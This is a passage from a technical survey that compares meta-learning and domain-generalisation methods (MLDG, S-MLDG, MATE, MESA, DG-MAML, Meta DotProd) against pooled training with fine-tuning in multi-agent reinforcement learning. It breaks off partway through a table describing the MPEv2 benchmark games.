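In *VA-FastNavi-MARL*, Zhang and colleagues study three robot arms that reach targets in a prescribed order, and treat each order as a task. An order such as 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 1 gives the sequence in which the arms take turns. Meta-training drew five orders at a time. Over 50 adaptation steps, the meta-trained controller reached a 100% success rate, and the arms had stopped colliding by about step 20. Of three standard MARL algorithms, MAPPO and MADDPG never solved the task, and MAAC improved at first and then got worse.

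Zhang and colleagues say that the training and test instructions differed in length and order. But they define the training distribution as arbitrary orders of the arms and list no held-out orders, so the test orders probably fall within that distribution. They don't report how many seeds they used for the adaptation curves. The five seeds they mention were for a separate test of how accurately the system recognises spoken and visual instructions, where accuracy ranged from 67% to about 95%.

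The baselines are other algorithms and do not include a pooled version of the same controller, which might have done very well. The controller's input includes a flag for each arm that marks it as waiting, executing or finished, and its policy also receives the current instruction. A single pooled policy might therefore learn to move whichever arm has the turn, in which case a new order would require no adaptation.

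### Fine-tuning as a rival to meta-learning

The case for insisting on the control comes mainly from single-agent research. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, observed that researchers had mostly tested meta-learning on variations of one task, such as a simulated robot that runs forwards or backwards. They used more varied tasks to compare pooled training followed by fine-tuning with three meta-learning methods: Reptile, which is closely related to first-order MAML; RL², which is memory-based; and PEARL, which summarises recent experience in a context variable.

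The easiest test used CoinRun, a platform game. Agents trained for 100 million steps on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, then adapted for 2 million steps on each of 20 new levels. Across five seeds, pooled training with fine-tuning learned fastest and reached the highest final performance, regardless of the number of training levels. Reptile also improved on the new levels but performed worse, and RL² did not improve.

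In the second test, a robot arm trained on ten tasks and was then tested on an eleventh, and this was repeated with five different held-out tasks. Fine-tuning matched Reptile, and both did much better than PEARL or training from scratch. In the third test, agents pretrained on up to ten Atari games and then trained for 100,000 steps on each of five new games. Results varied widely between games, and no form of pretraining reliably beat training from scratch. Mandi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning does at least as well as meta-learning, is simpler and needs less computation.

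They did not test MAML itself, but they cite a study by Anand and colleagues in which fine-tuning beat MAML and RL² on Meta-World. Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm. Its ML10 test has 10 training tasks and its ML45 test has 45. Each also has five held-out tasks that require different skills, such as closing a door or pulling a lever.

*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) later tested MAML and RL² on Meta-World, using ten seeds and allowing ten practice episodes on each held-out task. Under the benchmark's current reward functions, it found no statistical difference between the two methods and described overall performance as modest. Training MAML on more tasks barely changed its score. The study included no fine-tuning control.

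In Atamuradov's 2025 test of MAML on ML10, the average success rate on held-out tasks was 13.2%, and almost all the success came from two tasks. The robot closed a door in 42% of attempts and swept an object into a hole in 20%. It opened a drawer in 4% and never managed to pull a lever or place an object on a shelf. Atamuradov attributes the transfer to mechanical similarity, since the robot had practised opening doors and sweeping. That can't be the whole explanation, because the robot had also learned to close drawers, with 55% success, and this barely helped it open them. Early in meta-training, success was higher on the held-out tasks than on the training tasks. Held-out success later levelled off and fell slightly while training success kept rising to 21%, which looks like meta-overfitting.

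Fine-tuning a pooled agent remains a standard way to measure transfer. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, tests its agents by fine-tuning them on environments not used in training.

The single-agent results are a strong reason to run the control in teams, but they don't settle how it would come out when the task is hidden. Mandi and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can recognise from a single observation; for example, one frame is enough to tell Pong from Breakout. One policy can then behave differently in each task, so pooled training doesn't require a compromise between tasks. But in the matching game neither agent could observe the task, and fine-tuning could not change the convention that a pooled team had learned. Teams often face hidden differences of this kind, because an agent can see its partner's habits only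 by playing with it.

### Adapting through memory

An agent with memory can work out such a hidden difference during play, without changing its weights. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2021) tested this in two small games with a fixed partner.

In the lever game, two players each choose one of five levers at every step and earn a point if they match. A player can't reuse a lever until it has used all five. Each partner repeats its own fixed order, such as 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. In the speaker-listener game, one player sees which of five landmarks holds the reward and sends a message, and the other picks a landmark. Each partner has its own code that links messages to landmarks. Five items have 120 possible orders, so each game has 120 partners. Training used 60 of these partners, chosen at random, and testing used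 the other 60.

An episode lasts 50 steps, and the agent's memory resets at the start of each one, so the agent has only those 50 steps to adapt to its partner. An agent that already knew its partner's pattern would score 50, and one that chose at random would score about 10. Over five seeds, the agents' average scores with new partners were 35.0 in the lever game and 34.9 in the speaker-listener game.

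The agents managed this only if their network received the previous reward as an input. Without it, the same recurrent network scored below 10 in both games. In the lever game, this is because an agent observes only the time step, so the reward is its only evidence of what its partner did. Adding the agent's own previous action to the inputs helped further, presumably because the network could then connect the reward with the action that led to it.

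Charakorn and colleagues trained the network by ordinary reinforcement learning on a pool of partners, with no special outer objective, so the method amounts to pooled training for an agent that can remember its rewards. They did not compare it with fine-tuning, but fine-tuning would have had to work from the same 50 steps, which is very little data for estimating a gradient.

The agents also coped with some situations they had not trained for. They kept their performance in episodes of 500 steps and adjusted when the partner changed several times within an episode, although in the speaker-listener game they adapted more slowly to later partners than to the first. In the lever game, independent learners scored 48.8 with the partners they had trained with but 13.8 with partners from other training runs. The memory-based agents scored 32.6 with those independent learners, despite having trained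 only with scripted partners.

Scores fell as the number of training partners dropped from 60 to 45, 30 and 15. They also fell sharply when the agents trained with 60 similar partners, chosen so that some patterns never appeared in training. The agents still did well with their training partners, so this is another case of meta-overfitting. The main test, with 60 random partners out of 120, stayed within the training distribution.

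Both games also reward every correct choice immediately, which Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge makes adaptation easy. In Overcooked, a team must complete a long sequence of actions before it delivers a soup, so a single reward gives much less information about the partner. This may partly explain why the memory-based agents that Jing and colleagues tested there often did worse than random ones.

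### Giving the team a description of its task

A recurrent network has to discover for itself what is worth remembering. Schäfer, Storkey and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a separate network to describe the task. Their method, MATE (multi-agent task embeddings), has an encoder that reads the history $\tau$ of observations, actions and rewards. It outputs a probability distribution $q(z \mid \tau)$ over a short vector $z$, the task embedding. A decoder then uses $z$, together with the current observations and actions, to predict the next observations $o'$ and the rewards $r$. The two networks learn by minimising

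$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[ \lVert \hat{o}' - o' \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{r} - r \rVert^2 \right] + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big( q(z \mid \tau) \,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, I) \big),$$

where hats mark the decoder's predictions. The idea is that a task's dynamics and rewards identify it, so an embedding that helps to predict them must contain information about the task. The last term keeps the distribution close to a standard normal one, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Each agent's policy receives the mean and variance of the distribution as extra inputs, so it also knows how uncertain the description is.

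In independent MATE, each agent encodes only its own history. Centralised MATE uses one encoder for all the agents' histories, so the agents can't act separately after training. Mixed MATE keeps separate encoders but trains them on a weighted mixture of their embeddings, with more weight on whichever agent currently observes more of the task.

On a new task, Schäfer and colleagues freeze the encoders and continue to train the policies and critics. As a fine-tuning control, they train agents without embeddings for the same number of steps, after the same earlier training. Both groups use recurrent networks, so any gain from MATE is beyond what ordinary memory provides. The table gives selected final returns over five seeds. Each figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

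| Test task | Fine-tuning steps | From scratch | Fine-tuned, no embedding | Mixed MATE | Centralised MATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder-Push, 12 × 12 grid | 20 million | 0.69 | 1.24 | 2.32 | 2.07 |
| Boulder-Push, 20 × 20 grid | 20 million | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Boulder-Push, penalty for failed pushes | 20 million | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Warehouse, larger, two robots | 25 million | 0.02 | 8.54 | 7.96 | 10.90 |
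| Warehouse, corridor, four robots | 25 million | 50.13 | 42.75 | 43.96 | 45.53 |
| Warehouse, shelves on one side only | 50 million | 12.39 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3.08 |
| Foraging, larger grid, four agents | 5 million | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

MATE helped most in Boulder-Push, where two agents earn a reward only if they push a box together. The agents trained on an 8 × 8 grid. When failed pushes were penalised, the fine-tuned agents started well but learned to avoid the penalty by not pushing. Agents with independent or mixed embeddings learned to avoid failed pushes and kept pushing. With both the penalty and a larger grid, every method scored zero.

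Elsewhere the gains were small or absent. In a navigation game with a higher collision penalty at test time, the agents hardly changed their behaviour during fine-tuning, with or without MATE. Pretraining sometimes did harm. Training from scratch gave the highest return in seven of the 18 test tasks, including most of the foraging tasks. In the corridor warehouse, the pretrained robots never caught up with those trained from scratch because they explored less, and a task description is of little use without exploration.

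The reason for the Boulder-Push result is also uncertain. Schäfer and colleagues show that embeddings from different warehouse layouts form separate clusters, even for a layout absent from training. But in Boulder-Push the encoder trained on only one task, so it did not have to learn to distinguish between tasks. It may have helped there by summarising recent events in a useful way that the policy could not easily learn by itself.

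MATE fine-tunes for 5 to 50 million steps, which is hardly few-shot adaptation. In Boulder-Push, the agents trained four times as long on each test task as on the original task.

### Learning where to explore

Pretrained agents that stop exploring are a particular problem when the best outcome requires all agents to change their behaviour at the same time. *MESA* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses meta-learning to address this problem. It learns policies for exploring a new task, while an ordinary MARL algorithm learns the task itself.

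The motivating example is the climb game, in which two agents each have ten actions, one of which is special. The team receives a reward of 1 if both agents choose the special action (1 of the 100 joint actions), 0.5 if neither does (81) and 0 if only one does (18). When an agent's partner chooses at random, the special action gives an average reward of 0.1 and any other action gives 0.45, so agents that explore separately learn to avoid the special action. If they always tried the same action as each other, they would find the best outcome in one of every ten tries on average, instead of one in a hundred.

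Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified value function. With uniform random exploration, the number of steps needed to identify the best joint action grows at least linearly with the number of joint actions, which is exponential in the number of agents. If the two agents always explore by matching, a constant number of steps is enough.

MESA tries to learn such patterns from related tasks:

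1. The agents train on each training task, and the algorithm stores the states and joint actions that earned a high reward.
2. It trains an exploration policy to reach states and joint actions close to the stored ones. Repeated visits earn less and less, so the policy has a reason to move on.
3. It trains further exploration policies to cover the parts that the earlier ones missed.
4. On a new task, the team begins by playing many episodes with the exploration policies and gradually switches to its own policy. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from episodes that other policies generated, trains the team's policy on all of them.

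The tests of MESA used climb games, a version where agents move to landmarks on a plane, and a simulated swimmer whose two joints are separate agents. In the landmark and swimmer tests, MESA came close to the best reward or often reached it, while most of the baselines, which included QMIX and several methods designed for exploration, ended with a lower one.

One baseline, essentially the pooled control, was a shared policy that had trained on all the training tasks and kept learning on the new one. It had learned the safe, lower-reward behaviour in training and quickly returned to it, which is the same trap as in the matching game. This is good evidence that pooled training with fine-tuning can fail in teams. But Zhang and colleagues built every task around this trap, so the result doesn't show how often it occurs in other games.

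They also ran two transfer tests on a climb game with three agents and distant landmarks, which was harder than any training task. The exploration policies came from two-agent games in the first test and from three-agent games with closer landmarks in the second. The first test counts as out-of-domain by Koh and colleagues' definition, because it has more agents than any training task. Without further training, the exploration policies found high rewards much more often than random exploration did. Using more exploration policies helped, with diminishing returns, while the amount of meta-training needed grew in proportion to their number.

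With this help, the team consistently reached the high reward in the three-agent game. MADDPG, the algorithm that MESA used for training, learned only the lower-reward behaviour when it explored without that help. However, the transfer tests did not include the pooled baseline. MESA also had an advantage in those tests because the team's policy began by imitating the exploration policies. Although the exploration policies needed no adaptation, the team still had to learn its own policy for the new task.

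### The experiments side by side

The table lists the comparison in each study that comes closest to the pooled control. The last two rows concern single agents.

| Study | What changed in the test | Out-of-domain? | Closest baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Drivers' reward weights | No | Training on one other task, then fine-tuning | 0 collisions against 6 in 5,000 runs |
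| Chen and colleagues | Number, size, shape and position of structures | No | Pooled training, then fine-tuning | 87% success against 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues (VA-FastNavi-MARL) | Order in which the arms move | Probably not | Other MARL algorithms | 100% success; two of three baselines failed |
| Charakorn and colleagues | Partner's pattern or code | Only with the similar training partners | Same network without the reward input | 35 out of 50 against less than 10 |
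| Schäfer and colleagues (MATE) | Layout, grid size or penalty | In most tests | Same earlier training, then equal fine-tuning | Clear gains in Boulder-Push, mixed elsewhere |
| Zhang and colleagues (MESA) | Target positions or actions; in transfer tests, also team size or distance | Only in the transfer tests | Pooled training, then further learning; plain MADDPG in the transfer tests | Higher reward where the baseline got stuck |
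| Mandi and colleagues | Game level, robot task or whole game | Yes, except for game levels | Pooled training, then fine-tuning | No advantage for meta-learning |
| Atamuradov | Skill required of a robot arm | Yes | Untrained network | 13% success after adaptation |

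## MLDG and its sequential version: training for tasks with no chance to adapt

In the experiments above, the agents could usually learn something about the new task before their final evaluation, either through gradient steps or through memory. Some teams have no chance to adapt. For example, a rescue team that meets more obstacles than it trained with has to act at once, using the policy it already has. MLDG trains for this situation by using inner steps to check whether learning in some domains also helps in others.

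### The objective and one training round

Li, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generalize*, proposed MLDG for both supervised and reinforcement learning. In each round, the algorithm splits the source domains at random into two groups. Let $L_1$ be the loss on one group and $L_2$ the loss on the other, held-out group. In reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative of the average return. MLDG minimises

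$$L_1(\theta) + \beta L_2\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_1(\theta)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the inner step and $\beta$ sets the weight of the held-out loss.

Suppose that the source domains are games of Tag with one, two, three and four agents, and that a round holds out the two larger sizes. The round goes as follows:

1. Teams of one and two agents play with the current parameters $\theta$. These episodes give $L_1$ and its gradient.
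2. The algorithm takes one inner step, which gives the trial parameters $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_1(\theta)$.
3. Teams of three and four agents play new episodes with $\theta'$. These give the held-out loss $L_2(\theta')$.
4. The algorithm updates $\theta$ along the gradient of the whole objective and discards $\theta'$.

The next round draws a new split, so over time every domain appears in both groups. After training, the team plays the unseen task with $\theta$ rather than the trial parameters, which are biased towards the domains used in the last inner step.

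Step 3 needs new episodes for the same reason MAML's outer step does. MAML plays every task twice, before and after the inner step, but MLDG plays each domain only once per round. MLDG therefore needs about as many episodes as pooled training, although the held-out teams can't start playing until the inner step is complete.

The gradient in step 4 is

$$\nabla L_1(\theta) + \beta \left( I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_1(\theta) \right) \nabla L_2(\theta').$$

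This gradient contains the same kind of Hessian as MAML's, so it is also difficult to estimate the second derivatives from a few noisy episodes. The extra term $\nabla L_1(\theta)$ appears because MLDG will deploy $\theta$ as its policy, so its objective includes the loss at $\theta$ as well as the loss at the adapted parameters, which is the only loss in MAML's objective.

### A reward for gradients that agree

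For a small inner step, a first-order Taylor expansion shows how MLDG differs from pooled training. Moving the parameters by a small amount $\delta$ changes the held-out loss by about $\delta \cdot \nabla L_2(\theta)$. Here $\delta = -\alpha \nabla L_1(\theta)$, so

$$L_2\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_1(\theta)\big) \approx L_2(\theta) - \alpha \, \nabla L_1(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_2(\theta),$$

and the whole objective is approximately

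$$L_1(\theta) + \beta L_2(\theta) - \alpha\beta \, \nabla L_1(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_2(\theta).$$

The first two terms are pooled training, with a weight on the held-out domains. The last term rewards agreement between the gradients of the two groups of domains. Their dot product is positive when a step that helps one group also helps the other, and negative when it harms the other.

Suppose the policy has two parameters, with $\nabla L_1 = (2, 1)$ and $\nabla L_2 = (1, -3)$. The dot product is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-3) = -1$. An inner step of size 0.1 moves the parameters by $(-0.2, -0.1)$, which lowers the first loss by about 0.5 and raises the second by about 0.1. Pooled training uses the summed gradient $(3, -2)$, and a descent step with the same step size lowers the two losses by about 0.4 and 0.9, so the conflict goes undetected. MLDG adds a penalty of $0.1\beta$ at this point, which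 pushes training towards parameters where the conflict is smaller.

The reward for a larger dot product affects training only through the second derivatives of the losses, because the dot product's gradient is $\nabla^2 L_1 \nabla L_2 + \nabla^2 L_2 \nabla L_1$. If both losses are almost linear near $\theta$, as the original MAML paper suggested for its image network, the reward has little effect. It also vanishes when the policy is at a minimum of every source loss, because all the gradients are then zero. The reward can influence which solution training reaches, but it can't distinguish between two solutions that both fit the source domains perfectly.

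The dot product also depends on the lengths of the gradients. If the second gradient in the example were $(10, -30)$, the penalty would be ten times larger, even though the angle would still be about 98 degrees. Li and colleagues tried a variant that uses the cosine of the angle instead. They also tried replacing the held-out loss with the squared length of its gradient after the inner step, arguing that a good policy should need no further change in the held-out domains. Both variants beat pooled training on images, but by less than plain MLDG did.

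MLDG and MAML rank policies differently in the matching game, where both agents must choose A in task 1 and B in task 2, and each task is treated as a domain. With a step size of 1, MAML's best start was $(0.5, 0.5)$, where each agent chooses A half the time. From there, an inner step on task 1 makes both agents always choose A, which earns nothing in task 2. MLDG adds the starting score on the first task, 0.25, to the score on the held-out task after the step, 0, for a total of 0.25. If both agents always choose A from the start, the total is 1, whichever task is held out. MLDG therefore gives a higher score to this fixed convention, even though it left a MAML team unable to adapt.

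That is the right choice for a team that will never adapt, but pooled training leads to the same convention. If two tasks require opposite actions and the agents can't tell them apart, no zero-shot objective can produce a policy that acts correctly in both.

### The dot product in a team

If each agent has its own parameters $\theta^a$, the dot product is a sum over agents:

$$\nabla L_1 \cdot \nabla L_2 = \sum_a \nabla_{\theta^a} L_1 \cdot \nabla_{\theta^a} L_2.$$

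Suppose the two parameters in the earlier example belong to different agents. Agent 1 contributes $2 \times 1 = 2$, so what it learns in one group of domains helps in the other. Agent 2 contributes $1 \times (-3) = -3$, so what it learns in one group does harm in the other. If agent 2's contribution were $-1$, the total would be positive, and MLDG would reward the team for agreement even though agent 2 was still learning something that doesn't transfer.

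Separate parameters cause a further problem when the domains are team sizes. A fourth agent plays only in four-agent games, so its gradient is zero in every other domain and adds nothing to the dot products between gradients from different team sizes. MLDG therefore can't measure whether that agent's learning transfers. A shared network avoids this because games of every size update the same weights.

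Differences in scale also matter more than they do for images. In Tag, the reward sums penalties over all agents, so larger teams can have much larger losses and gradients. A domain with a large team could therefore dominate the dot product even if it isn't the hardest to generalise to.

With QMIX as the backbone, $L_1$ and $L_2$ would normally be squared errors in the joint value. Agreement would then mean that correcting the value estimates for small teams also corrects them for large ones. The algorithm could compute both losses from stored transitions but, as in the drone experiment by Eldeeb and Alves, a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher return.

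### Testing along a sequence of domains

MLDG pools the domains in the inner group and does not use the differences between them. *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) changed this with S-MLDG, which tests the policy on one domain after another. The idea comes from lifelong learning, where each new problem builds on the earlier ones.

In each round, S-MLDG shuffles all $N$ source domains. It measures the loss on the first with the current parameters. It then measures the loss on each later domain after an inner step on the combined losses of those before it, and adds up the results. With three domains, numbered in their shuffled order, the objective is

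$$L_1(\theta) + \beta L_2\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_1\big) + \beta L_3\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla (L_1 + L_2)\big).$$

In Tag, one round might take a step on two-agent games and test on four-agent games, then take a step on both and test on three-agent games. The next round would use another order. After training, the team plays with $\theta$, as in MLDG.

Expanding the two trial losses as before gives

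$$L_1 + \beta L_2 + \beta L_3 - \alpha\beta \left( \nabla L_1 \cdot \nabla L_2 + \nabla L_1 \cdot \nabla L_3 + \nabla L_2 \cdot \nabla L_3 \right).$$

In S-MLDG, every pair of domains contributes to the reward. If we add a third gradient, $(1, 1)$, to the example above, the dot products are $-1$ for domains 1 and 2, $3$ for domains 1 and 3, and $-2$ for domains 2 and 3. An MLDG round that holds out domain 3 takes the dot product of $(1, 1)$ with the combined gradient of the other two, $(3, -2)$, and gets $+1$. This leaves out the conflict between domains 1 and 2. S-MLDG includes that conflict, but the three dot products in this example add up to zero, so the total reward is zero even though two of the three pairs disagree.

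In the sequential paper, Li and colleagues count $N$ distinct training episodes for MLDG, one for each choice of held-out domain, and $N!$ for S-MLDG, one for each order. With three domains, MLDG has 3 episodes and S-MLDG has 6. With six domains, they have 6 and 720. Li and colleagues argue that this much greater variety should improve generalisation. Their count for MLDG assumes one held-out domain at a time, but the 2018 control experiments held out two of six, which allows 15 splits.

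The factorial overstates the difference when the inner step is small. With $\beta = 1$, the expanded objective is the same for every order, because shuffling the domains only rearranges the sum, so the orders differ only in terms of $\alpha^2$ and higher. MLDG also covers every pair once it has held out every domain. In the example, its three rounds give dot products of 2, $-3$ and 1, which add up to twice the S-MLDG total. Up to first order, S-MLDG covers in every round the pairs that MLDG covers over several, and the two differ mainly in how much weight they give to agreement.

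The order did matter in the experiments of Li and colleagues, because they gave the last domain extra weight and sometimes used large inner steps. On one benchmark, the inner step size $\alpha$ was 0.9 and the outer step size only 0.001. The expansion may be inaccurate for an inner step that large, so it can't fully explain the results there.

### The fast first-order version

S-MLDG in its full form is expensive because every trial loss brings in second derivatives. The fast first-order version avoids them:

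1. Copy the current parameters $\theta$ to $\tilde{\theta}$.
2. Shuffle the domains.
3. Take one ordinary gradient step on each domain in turn, starting each step where the last one ended.
4. Move the original parameters part of the way to the result: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma(\tilde{\theta} - \theta)$.

When $\beta = 1$, this moves $\theta$ in exactly the direction that S-MLDG would give without second derivatives.

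It is less obvious why plain gradient steps should reward agreement. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two domains at the starting point, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ their Hessians. After a step on domain 1, the gradient of domain 2 is approximately $g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$, so the two steps together follow $g_1 + g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$. The opposite order gives $g_1 + g_2 - \alpha H_1 g_2$. The average of the two is

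$$g_1 + g_2 - \frac{\alpha}{2} \left( H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2 \right) = g_1 + g_2 - \frac{\alpha}{2} \nabla (g_1 \cdot g_2).$$

Descending along this direction lowers both losses and raises the dot product. The full objective with $\beta = 1$ has $\alpha$ in place of $\alpha/2$, so the first-order version gives the dot product half the weight.

The procedure has the same form as Reptile, which was introduced in the MAML section. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) developed Reptile for few-shot learning, and its analysis has the same dot product, but all the steps in a Reptile round use batches from a single task. In Tag, a Reptile round might take all its steps on games with three agents, while a round of fast S-MLDG would take one step on each team size. Reptile therefore rewards agreement between batches of the same task, which helps the learner to generalise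 from a little data when it adapts. *Sequential Reptile* (2021), a paper on multilingual learning, calls the lack of alignment between different tasks a critical limitation.

Fast S-MLDG is also close to ordinary training. With $\gamma = 1$, it would be gradient descent on one domain at a time, in random order. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9 on two of their three benchmarks, so it differs from pooled training there mostly because each batch comes from a single domain and the last domain has extra weight. This similarity keeps training time low. On an image benchmark, 3,000 training iterations took 11.0 minutes, the same as pooled training, compared with 49.8 minutes for MLDG and 72.6 for the slower first-order form of S-MLDG.

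### DG-MAML and Meta DotProd

Language researchers developed two related objectives, DG-MAML and Meta DotProd.

Despite its name, DG-MAML is much closer to MLDG than to MAML. Its objective is MLDG's with $\beta = 1$. *Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Wang, Lapata and Titov, 2020) uses it to train a parser that turns questions into database queries. Each database is a domain, and the parser must handle new databases without further training.

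DG-MAML differs mainly in how it makes its splits. Li and colleagues had a handful of domains and divided all of them in every round. Wang and colleagues had 146 training databases, so in each round they drew two random sets with no database in common and took 12 questions from each. They assume that two random sets of training databases differ in much the same way as training and test do. This is plausible for a large and varied collection of databases, but less so for Tag, where the tests have more agents than any training game.

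They also tried DG-FMAML, a version without second derivatives, which adds the gradient on the first batch to the gradient on the second batch, taken after the inner step. Fast S-MLDG follows the same direction when there are two domains. The table gives accuracy on new databases, averaged over three runs.

| Questions | Ordinary training | DG-FMAML | DG-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.6% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
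| English, without word-matching features | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.5% |
| Chinese, with English databases | 29.7% | 32.5% | 34.3% |

The word-matching features help the parser generalise by linking words in a question to the names of columns and tables. DG-MAML helped more when these features were absent or, as with the Chinese questions, useless. Training took 24 hours with DG-MAML, 13 with DG-FMAML and 10 without either. The gain in English was small compared with the gap that remained between familiar and new databases. The ordinary parser's best run scored 78.2% when it had trained on the databases in the test, but only 56.4% on new ones.

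Meta DotProd computes the reward for agreement directly. In MLDG, its weight is $\alpha\beta$, so a designer who wants more of it has to take a larger inner step, which makes the expansion less accurate, or put more weight on the held-out loss. Kedia, Chinthakindi and Ryu (2021), in *Beyond Reptile*, separate the two:

1. Compute the gradients $G_1$ and $G_2$ of two batches.
2. Take a tiny temporary step along $-G_1$, with $\alpha = 10^{-7}$, and recompute the second gradient as $G_{2,1}$.
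3. Calculate $(G_{2,1} - G_2)/\alpha$, which is approximately $-H_2 G_1$.
4. Undo the temporary step and update the parameters along $G_1 + G_2 + 0.1 \, (G_{2,1} - G_2)/\alpha$.

When the two batches come in random order, the added term is on average half the gradient of $-G_1 \cdot G_2$, so it pushes the gradients towards agreement. The factor of 0.1 sets the term's weight, regardless of $\alpha$.

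The tiny step can cause rounding errors. Standard 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, so many of the changes in step 2 may be lost to rounding, and dividing by $10^{-7}$ magnifies any error that remains. In a test on one language model, Kedia and colleagues found that the dot product stayed 50–100% higher than in ordinary training, so the method had the intended effect there. These errors might do more harm when gradients are noisier.

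More importantly, Meta DotProd differs from MLDG in drawing both batches from the same dataset. Like Reptile, it rewards agreement between samples of one task and doesn't simulate a change of domain. If each batch mixed all the team sizes in Tag, the dot product would be a poor measure of whether learning from small teams helps large ones. A designer could draw each batch from a different domain, but that would change the method.

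The original results therefore concern ordinary accuracy more than performance on new domains. With the language model BERT, Meta DotProd raised the score on a reading-comprehension test from 80.6 to 81.9, while Reptile reached 81.0 and first-order MAML 80.9. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it raised BERT's accuracy from 77.5% to 80.0%, but RoBERTa, a stronger model, stayed at 87.3%. The third gradient adds about 50% to the computation. Using it on only some batches cut the added computation to about 10% and kept most of the gain in reading comprehension.

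### Gains over pooled training

MLDG's original tests all involved a single learner. PACS contains 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A classifier trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. VLCS uses the same design with four collections of photographs, and IXMAS uses it with five camera views of human actions. In cart-pole, a controller moves a cart to balance a pole. The pole's length differs between domains, and in one version the cart's mass does too. In mountain car, the controller must drive an underpowered car up hills whose height varies between domains.

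The table combines results from both papers by Li and colleagues. The image and action rows show accuracy in per cent, and the control rows show average return in domains absent from training.

| Test | Pooled training | MLDG | S-MLDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, older network (AlexNet) | 67.2 | 70.0 | not tested |
| PACS, newer network (ResNet-18) | 79.1 | 80.7 | 81.5 |
| VLCS | 71.2 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
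| IXMAS | 92.2 | 91.9 | 92.8 |
| Cart-pole, pole length | 97.4 | 165.3 | not tested |
| Cart-pole, length and mass | 144.2 | 170.8 | not tested |
| Mountain car | −141.4 | −125.7 | not tested |

On images, MLDG gained between one and three percentage points over pooled training, and on IXMAS it fell slightly behind. The largest gain was 2.8 points, with an AlexNet classifier. That classifier scored 67.9 with $\alpha = 0$, which leaves a form of pooled training, so the inner step accounts for about 2.1 of those points. Later comparisons have cast doubt on gains of this size over carefully tuned pooled training.

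Li and colleagues compared S-MLDG with MLDG on three benchmarks, and S-MLDG did better on each by about one point. The fast version did nearly as well, scoring 81.4, 72.8 and 92.7. But they chose different inner step sizes and a different weight for the last domain on each benchmark, so the improvement may come as much from these settings as from the sequence. On IXMAS, Undo-Bias, an older method that separates a shared model from a correction for each domain, scored 93.0 and beat both versions.

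The sequential paper also reports that the source dataset was harder to identify with a classifier from the features that MLDG and S-MLDG learned. Such features suit image recognition, where a dog has the same label in every style. They may suit a team of agents less well, because the best strategy can change with the number of agents. When it does, the policy needs features that reveal which domain it is in.

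The control results are the closest of these to cooperative MARL. They look much stronger, but part of MLDG's 68-point advantage when only the pole length varied comes from an unstable baseline. Pooled training did unusually badly there, with an average return of 97.4 and a spread of 73 over ten repetitions, while a policy trained on one randomly chosen length scored 133.7. When length and mass both varied, pooled training was steadier and the advantage shrank to 27 points out of a possible 200. In mountain car, both methods failed in 5% of trials, and the returns in the table exclude those trials.

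The variants of MLDG were less reliable on control tasks than on image tasks. The variant that penalises the norm of the held-out gradient scored 175.3 on pole length, better than MLDG itself, but failed every trial in mountain car. The cosine variant never failed in mountain car but took more than twice as long as MLDG to reach the top.

The pole-length test also required mostly interpolation. Li and colleagues drew three of nine evenly spaced lengths at random for testing and trained on the other six, so on average about 70% of the test lengths lay between two training lengths. The out-of-domain tests in Tag always require extrapolation. Koh and colleagues added MLDG, S-MLDG, DG-MAML and Meta DotProd to a QMIX team in these tests and saw no meaningful improvement overall.

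## Domain-generalisation objectives tested on a multi-agent benchmark

Koh and colleagues tested MLDG, S-MLDG, DG-MAML and Meta DotProd against their own method, FlickerFusion, which hides some entities from each agent so that the agent's input stays within the size used in training. They first posted the work in October 2024 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They describe it as the most thorough examination so far of general-purpose domain-generalisation objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning. In one test, a team trained with plain QMIX scored 719 points, while a team trained with QMIX and MLDG scored −12,763.

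### Six games and twelve tests

The benchmark, MPEv2, extends the Multi Particle Environments, a popular set of small games in which circular entities move around a flat square. Koh and colleagues adapted three of the original games (Spread, Tag and Adversary) and wrote three new ones (Repel, Guard and Hunt). At each time step an agent stays still or moves left, right, down or up. Every agent observes the full state, and the team shares one reward. Adversaries and moving targets follow fixed rules.

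| Game | What the agents should do | Reward at each time step | Steps | Play area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Cover all the targets | Minus each target's distance to its nearest agent | 100 | 2 × 2 |
| Repel | Keep away from adversaries that chase them | Each adversary's distance to its nearest agent, minus a penalty for leaving the play area | 150 | 5 × 5 |
| Tag | Avoid contact with adversaries that chase them | −2 for each contact, minus a penalty for leaving the play area | 200 | 4 × 4 |
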